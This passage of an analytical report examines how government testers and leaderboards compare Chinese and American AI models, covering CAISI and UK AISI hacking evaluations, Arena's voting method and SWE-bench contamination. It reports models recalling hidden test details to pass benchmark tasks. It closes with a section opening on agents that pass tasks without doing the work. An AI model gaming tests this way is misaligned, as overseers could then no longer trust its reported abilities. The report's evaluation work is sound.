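The tests also require different skills. The questions in FrontierScience and the mathematics sets have short answers, while PortBench and the hacking challenges are long tasks in which an early mistake can spoil the rest. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that Chinese models were weaker at some of this longer work. Cybench is public, yet GPT-5's odds of success on it were about four times Kimi's, although the two were level on SMT. Contamination of the Chinese model could only have narrowed that gap. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public,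 so V4's low score there is better evidence of a weakness in cybersecurity than of cheating elsewhere.

A cleaner test would copy Recht and colleagues' method for image classifiers. CAISI could follow the SWE-Bench Verified procedure to write new tasks from bugs that were still unfixed when the models finished training. If V4's odds of solving a task fell much further than GPT-5.5's, contamination would be the likely reason.

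### Objections to CAISI's method

A tester can make almost any model look weak by choosing tests it does badly on. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This is a good answer to the charge that it picked favorable tables afterwards, as face recognition vendors do, although CAISI gives no date for the commitment and outsiders have to take its word. The set may still have been unbalanced from the start. For example, none of the nine benchmarks tests writing, translation or conversation in Chinese, and hacking gets a fifth of the weight, which is reasonable for an agency with national security duties but may not be for an ordinary buyer.

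The set of benchmarks also changes. In July CAISI added ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on a web browser's software, and its results for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2 or a domain for abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 had accounted for about a third of GPT-5.5's weighted lead over V4. There may be good reasons for both changes, but they mean that lags estimated in May and July do not measure quite the same thing.

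Nobody outside CAISI can repeat the PortBench result. In May CAISI promised to describe the benchmark in detail, but its July report included only a short paragraph on it. DeepSeek cannot check the tasks for errors or argue that V4's solutions were right. As with NIST's secret photographs, outsiders must rely on the tester to find and correct its own errors, and CAISI has had little time to build a record of doing so.

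V4's results on the public benchmarks are easier to check than GPT-5.5's, because anyone with enough computers can run the same version of V4. According to the July report, CAISI tested a version of GPT-5.5 that the public cannot use, with some of OpenAI's safeguards disabled so that it would refuse fewer tasks. GPT-5.5's 71% on hacking challenges is therefore a fair measure of what OpenAI has built, but an ordinary customer might get a lower score.

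A tester can also handicap a model by running it badly. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, let V4 think for as long as it could, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a serious fault in the basic setup is unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, and it would not reveal a problem that arises only when V4 uses tools over many steps. Apart from ARC-AGI-2, V4 did worst on tests that involve this kind of tool use, so reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent results would have been more reassuring.

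Small details of the setup can affect scores more than the differences between models do. For its July mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, that told the model how to format its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower. By comparison, GPT-5.5's largest lead over V4 on any of the mathematics benchmarks was 3 points.

CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model in the cost comparison, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI had excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This filter picks a tough competitor for V4 on price, but it also excludes American models with a significantly higher price per token even if they need fewer tokens. CAISI also counted only tasks that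 both models solved, so its figures leave out the cost of failed attempts.

Which model is cheaper depends on the work.

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has stored from an earlier step | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than twice as much to process a new document but a fifth as much to process the same text again, which agents do at every step. Whatever its limits, the comparison favored DeepSeek, and CAISI published it. In September 2025, CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance.

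### A tester whose government is in the race

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the government uses its results politically. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released that same week. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

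The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the issue again after the V4 report, saying that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It added that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the countries widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. The British government's testers, UK AISI, put a different Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a smaller lag than CAISI reported for V4. This disagreement does not prove bias, since the testers used different tasks.

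The published scores do not look like the work of an agency trying to make V4 look bad. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the six public benchmarks outside the hacking test, and level with GPT-5.5 on one. For years NIST also published face recognition rankings with Chinese companies at the top, while the rest of the US government was restricting those companies.

Political control over which results CAISI may publish is a more realistic danger than altered scores. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about instability at CAISI. The White House had removed the center's new leader, Collin Burns, in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments, and asked for an explanation.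 He also objected that CAISI no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had told it to study that censorship in its own AI plan. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

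Fixing the benchmarks in advance does not prevent selective publication. If officials withheld reports in which a Chinese model did well, every published score could be accurate and the public would still overestimate the American lead. NIST guards against this in face recognition by publishing every completed result under the developer's name. CAISI chooses which models to test and has not promised to publish every result.

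## Kimi K3 and the differing estimates of China's lag

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company based in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eleven weeks after CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 was the stronger model, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Within a week, some commentators had called it level with the best American models, while British and American government testers had found it far behind them at hacking. Estimates of China's lag that year ranged from a few weeks to eight months. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tasks, and much of the rest from the choice of models.

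### Moonshot's own benchmarks

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI claimed "frontier-level performance" but conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It published scores on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted how often K3 beat each American model.

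| American model | Days released before K3 | Benchmarks on which K3 scored higher, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 12 |

K3's 19 wins against Sol on 35 benchmarks are very weak evidence that it is the better model. If the two were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 16 would occur about three times in four. The count also depends on which benchmarks Moonshot included. Twelve tested vision, twelve tested work as an agent, eight tested coding, and three tested knowledge and reasoning. None tested hacking or the handling of very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. Replacing two of K3's wins with tests on which it did worse than Sol would have put Sol ahead. One of those might have been a mathematics test, since K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old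 model, in early results on the hard problems of FrontierMath.

Another blogger, thezvi, objected in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, so K3 typically used far more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests. The extra tokens matter for cost, but maximum effort was K3's only setting at launch, so the scores describe the product that customers received.

### Users' votes and public indexes

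On Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a rating like those in chess. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, K3 beat Fable 5 and Sol at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. In the text ranking, it was ahead of Opus 4.8. Voters are good judges of whether a web page looks attractive and works, but they are less likely to notice a mistake in a long piece of technical work. The front-end ranking also covers only one kind of programming.

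K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, pointed out that these rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not use. scaling01 objected that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight. He considered the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

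### The joint British and American test

On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published the results of two hacking tests of Kimi K3. Until then, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model at hacking. The table's figures come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's count of complete attacks, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

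| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on a simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in browser software and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Models earn credit for intermediate stages, so K3 scored 32% without finishing any task. The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended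 systems by itself if someone gave it initial access.

The average number of steps is better evidence than the single complete attack. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so K3's true rate could easily be several times what the testers saw.

The testers also gave K3 an overall score for hacking, on the same kind of scale as CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4. They calculated it from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas of hacking, so they gave K3 a wider margin of error. That margin mainly allows for luck on 41 tasks. If K3 is worse at ExploitBench than at other kinds of hacking, its overall score is too low whatever the margin. The simulated network test offers some reassurance, because it requires other skills and K3 still placed between GLM-5.2 and the American leaders.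 UK AISI and CAISI attributed the small selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but didn't say what the difficulty was.

Each attempt on the network had a limit of 100 million tokens, and K3 might have gone further with more. Some evidence suggests that such limits do not change the comparison much. Britain's AISI raised the limit on shorter tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

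The same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models, though. The institute estimated that one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts help a weak model a great deal if it occasionally succeeds. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, K3 would need 22 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one complete attack.

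The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, as with GPT-5.5 in CAISI's earlier tests. They did not need to do this for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are a poor guide to what a criminal can obtain, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

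### How much elicitation could matter

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance in a test. Testers who have spent years working with American models may do this less well for a new Chinese one and so exaggerate its lag. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models in its study and thinks it "likely slightly underestimates" their best performance. It also ran them on other companies' servers rather than their developers' own, and wrong server settings can lower a model's scores.

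CAISI's scale, with 400 points to a tenfold increase in odds and American progress of about 58 points a month, allows a rough estimate of the error. If better elicitation multiplies a model's odds of success by R, it reduces the measured lag by about

400 × log₁₀(R) / 58 months.

| Improvement in score from better elicitation | R | Reduction in lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1.2 | 0.6 months |
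| 32% to 48% | 2.0 | 2 months |
| 32% to 76% | 6.7 | 5.7 months |

A better prompt might take a few weeks off K3's estimated lag, and a much better set of tools might take off a month or two. K3's odds of success on ExploitBench would have to be nearly seven times as high to match those of the leading American models. Only a serious fault in the setup would likely hide that much ability, and K3 completed one full attack on the simulated network, which suggests that its tools worked there.

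Private testers using their own setups also disagreed about K3. thezvi cites one who found it about as good as GPT-5.5 on a private security benchmark, and another who found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his own security benchmarks. The second tester was puzzled because K3 was good at coding, which uses much the same skills as finding flaws in software.

The Decoder suggests that the weakness was real and came from K3's training. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned largely from Fable would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. That would explain the scores, but so would any other training that included little hacking.

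### What each estimate of the lag compares

UK AISI published its study before it had tested K3. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, eight of which require an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute estimated from these results that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025.

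The institute compares open models with closed ones because it wants to know how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download today's best hacking ability. The developer's nationality makes no difference to that. Epoch AI, a research organization, compares countries instead, combining many benchmarks into one index by a method similar to CAISI's. It finds that from 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a typical case, scored 145 in November 2025, nearly seven months after OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April.

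Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Arena ratings, and gives the gap as a percentage. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, so the American lead was 39 points, or 2.7%. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". But the percentage has no useful meaning, because Arena's scale, like CAISI's, has an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged and reduce the gap to 1.6%. If Arena's points work like those in chess, a lead of 39 means that voters prefer the American model's answer

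1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

of the time. The lead can also be converted into months. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, so 39 points took American developers about five months. The lag that Stanford HAI described as almost gone was therefore similar to the one UK AISI measured.

| Estimate | Groups compared | Tasks | Chinese or open models | Mythos Preview included? | Result |
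|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Countries | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro | Tested, but too strong to affect the lag | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Countries | Many benchmarks combined | Best Chinese model at each date | Not yet announced | 7 months on average |
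| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Countries | Users' votes | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Not yet announced | 2.7%, or about 5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, Epoch AI's method | Countries | Many benchmarks combined | Kimi K3 | Estimated, but too strong to affect the lag | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | Countries | Nine benchmarks, mostly agent work and short coding | Kimi K3 | No | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

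Whether an estimate compares countries or compares open models with closed ones explains little of the disagreement. In March the best open-weight model was only 10 Arena points behind the best Chinese model, a gap equal to little more than a month of American progress. The distinction doesn't matter for K3, V4 and GLM-5.2, which are all Chinese and open.

Most of the apparent conflict between CAISI and UK AISI disappears when the same model is compared. CAISI's eight months is for V4, whereas UK AISI's range depends mostly on the stronger GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, V4 did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American model at hacking even when it was new. V4's lag there was therefore more than seven months, which is close to CAISI's figure and outside UK AISI's headline range. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, places V4's result on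 the short tasks somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (Clark, in *Import AI 465*), which would make the lag anything from five to eight and a half months.

The choice of tasks affects the estimated lag most. On the same day, scaling01 estimated K3's lag at about a month and a half using the Artificial Analysis index and about five months using Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so he calculated a preliminary one from the available benchmark results. He gives more weight to the longer estimate, which is reasonable because Epoch AI's method accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it distinguishes between models.

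Part of that difference arises because the Artificial Analysis index left out Mythos Preview. K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days older, so the index gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 100 days before K3 came out, and both scaling01 and thezvi judged it clearly stronger than K3. If it would also have outscored K3 on the index, American developers had passed K3's level at least 3.3 months before K3's release, and the omission understated the lag by about two months. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and counting from that date would make the lag 4.7 months. A fair comparison on that basis would also require knowing when Moonshot's staff first had K3.

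The figure of 4.4 to 5.3 months looks more precise than it is. It is the time since the releases of the two American models that scored just above and just below K3, and it doesn't account for the error in K3's own score. scaling01's 90% interval for that score is 4.3 points wide, which equals more than three and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate of 14.3 points a year. scaling01 also fitted trend lines to both countries' models and got a lag of 6.1 months. thezvi's guess was six months, with a minimum of four.

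All these lags also depend on the day of measurement. thezvi notes that China looks one day further behind for every day without a new Chinese model, then appears to catch up when one arrives. V4 was eight months behind in April. If no other Chinese company had released anything better, the lag would have grown to nearly eleven months by the day before K3's launch, even if American models had not improved. Estimates made when a Chinese model is released therefore tend to measure the lag near its lowest point.

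### How officials and the press used the numbers

The Axios article declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It compared K3's results on Arena with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek lagged by eight months, and suggested that the American cushion "may have collapsed". The apparent collapse came largely from the change of test. Measured with Epoch AI's method, the lag fell from an average of seven months to about five. thezvi called the Axios headline wrong and complained that similar arguments had repeatedly persuaded people in Washington. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went almost as far as Axios, writing that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

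Reporters had treated Stanford HAI's figures similarly in April. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that China had taken "a bite out of the U.S.'s lead" and described a shrinking gap in Arena scores. The gap had shrunk since 2023, but the American lead had grown almost eightfold between February 2025, when the best Chinese model was only 5 points behind, and March 2026.

People also used K3's rankings to support policies they already favored. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the rankings showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when Chinese companies spent so much less. A leaderboard records only how the finished models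 perform, so it can't be used to determine which of these explanations is right.

Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over the alleged copying of American models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the Chinese government called such threats "technological bullying". In the same article, technology specialist Alvin Graylin said Chinese companies charge a tenth of American prices for comparable models. K3 was not that much cheaper, costing $0.95 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $1.06 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5.

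Chinese state media picked out the favorable results, as they had with face recognition. Four days after the launch, China Daily published *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). The joint assessment then gave reporters an unfavorable number. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the assessment as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. The assessment was a good reason to doubt that K3 matched American models at everything. But it did not contradict the Arena ranking, because K3 could be far behind at hacking and still be among the best at building websites.

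### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and promised to release its weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished base model to carry out tasks. The company reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights.

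UK AISI nevertheless found the new model much closer to the American frontier at hacking than K3 had been. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. The institute treats Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, as the best that closed models could do at that time. The lag was therefore about four months when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, and about five when it published the weights.

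The institute did not use these networks for its July results, so it is impossible to say exactly how much better K3.1 Pro is than K3. But both have the same base model, and three months of further training apparently removed much of the weakness that UK AISI and CAISI had measured. The July scores fairly described K3 as Moonshot first released it but poorly predicted what developers could make of it.

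Forecasts based on the general indexes also predicted too long a lag for this kind of task. In July scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's overall ability around 23 December, and almost certainly not before 7 November. K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, matched the later Mythos 5 on the British networks. The result does not refute his forecast of overall ability, because K3.1 Pro may still be behind in mathematics or other fields.

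UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since its July estimate of four to seven months. Over the same period, the hacking ability of the best downloadable models rose from GLM-5.2's level, roughly that of American models from the previous winter, to that of the best closed models of June.

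## How language-model developers raise their benchmark scores

One of Kimi K3's most widely reported successes was on Arena. Developers in both countries advertise their Arena rankings and prepare for the test as face recognition vendors prepare for NIST's, but with more freedom. They can try many versions of a model in private, and they may have trained their models on the answers to public benchmarks. Their models can also search for shortcuts during the test, which face recognition software does not do.

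### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. Arena can't rank models simply by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that it beats model j at

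P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena calculates the model strengths that best fit the recorded votes. If voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B is twice as strong as a third model, C, then A is three times as strong as C, and voters should prefer A to C 75% of the time, even if Arena has never paired them. The published rating is the logarithm of the strength, and on Arena's scale A leads B by about 70 points.

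Most leads at the top are much smaller. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 points. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 12th with 1,489. An 18-point lead means voters would prefer Fable 5's answer to K3's about 53% of the time.

The method assumes that a model is equally strong on all kinds of prompts, so the mix of prompts can change a ranking, as the mix of faces can in a face recognition test. Chinese prompts made up 16.4% of the total in March 2024 but only 6.2% in January 2025. Suppose a Chinese model wins 60% of its battles against an American rival on Chinese prompts and 49% on all others. With the March 2024 mix, it would win 50.8% of all battles and rank above its rival. With the January 2025 mix, it would win 49.7% and rank below its rival, even if neither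 model had changed.

### Private tests of many versions

These figures on prompts come from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of Arena. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on Arena, and others came from universities and a nonprofit institute. They studied records of two million battles involving 243 models.

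From January to March 2025, they also sent their own prompts to Arena and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Alibaba and StepFun, both Chinese, had one each. This method can miss versions or credit them to the wrong company, because a model may not identify its developer correctly. But the counts are good evidence that a few large companies tested far more versions than anyone else. Those companies could see all their scores and publish only the best.

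A version can score highest by luck or because voters prefer it. Singh and colleagues tried to estimate the total benefit by simulation, but their paper gives conflicting figures, about 100 points for ten versions in a summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. The result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had to assume.

Arena, then called LMArena, made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and said it disappears as new votes come in. That is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score roughly 14 points too high.

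Singh and colleagues also ran two experiments on Arena. They first submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Given the margins of error, a difference of at least 17 points would arise by chance about 25% of the time. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

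New votes do not remove a real preference of this kind, and Arena's 11-point estimate does not include it. If the true scores of a developer's versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 versions will be about 40 points above their average. In September 2026, only 27 points separated first place from 22nd.

Arena replied that helping developers find their best model "is a good thing". This is fair if Arena's voters want what other customers want. Otherwise, the developer is choosing the version that suits the test.

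### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena result for its Maverick model. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that earned this rank was a variant that Meta had optimized for conversation and that the public could not download. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to The Decoder (2025).

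The fall of thirty places may overstate the difference between the models. The Decoder noted that scores were often very close, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one that earned that rank.

Meta had some defense, because Arena did not expressly forbid customized models and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Arena said in a statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

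### Votes and prompts as training data

Arena also gives developers useful data, because each prompt it sends to a company's servers shows the company what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles. The highest share for any model from Reka, a small American company, was 3.3%.

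Arena objected that the paper had put open models' share at 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and counted open-weight models separately. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also adjusts for this in its ratings, but the adjustment does not give other developers the prompts they missed. The imbalance could put Chinese companies at a disadvantage, since many of their leading models are open-weight.

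To test how Arena data affects performance, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. An OpenAI model then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The table also shows the copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

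| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting, because the copies improved on Arena's prompts but not on MMLU. The experiment does show that a developer can learn a good deal from Arena's data. But practice at answering users' questions is unlikely to teach a model more facts, so MMLU is a poor test of whether the improvement is general. New prompts from people who don't use Arena would have been a better test. Arena also pointed out that no humans voted in the experiment, so its results don't show how many rating points the data would add.

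Some Arena prompts recur, which would help a model that had memorized them. Of the prompts Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. But most prompts are new each month, so Arena is much harder to memorize than a fixed set of questions.

### Arena's current rules

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that are publicly available or about to be. A developer that gets a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the developer does not. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired.

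If a developer tested a model privately, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, so a lucky result in private testing doesn't become the lasting score. But developers may still test as many versions as Arena has room for, receive the results in private, and release the version voters like best. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

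Arena now also makes its money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluations for AI developers and other businesses were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million by June. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and Arena described itself as the neutral third party the world needs. There is no evidence that it has changed a rating to please a customer, and outsiders can check some of its work because it publishes its ranking code and part of its data. But Arena would lose income if stricter rules on private testing drove away its largest customers.

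### SWE-bench Verified

Developers face a different temptation when the tasks and answers are public. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails until the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

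OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older version and discard the faulty ones. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required details that the task description did not specify. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

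These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%. In CAISI's tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6%, so it must have passed roughly 30 of the faulty tasks. A good programmer might occasionally guess a missing name, but a model could supply it by remembering the original solution.

OpenAI found signs of this in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it.

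OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized about each task, in up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions. Opus reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

This proves that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points that added to their scores. It could have happened without cheating, because the projects are popular and a developer that trains on public code will collect the solutions unless it filters them out. OpenAI tested no Chinese models, but its results make it harder to treat contamination as a Chinese problem. They also fit the earlier comparison, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini both did much better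 on SWE-bench Verified than on CAISI's private software test.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that a model can pass with an incomplete solution, so the errors can raise scores as well as lower them.

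CAISI used SWE-bench Verified to compare DeepSeek with American models in May 2026, three months after OpenAI stopped using it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Models that look for shortcuts

A language model working as an agent may find its own way to pass a task without doing the work, whereas face recognition software would break NIST's rules during a test only if its developer had written code to do so.

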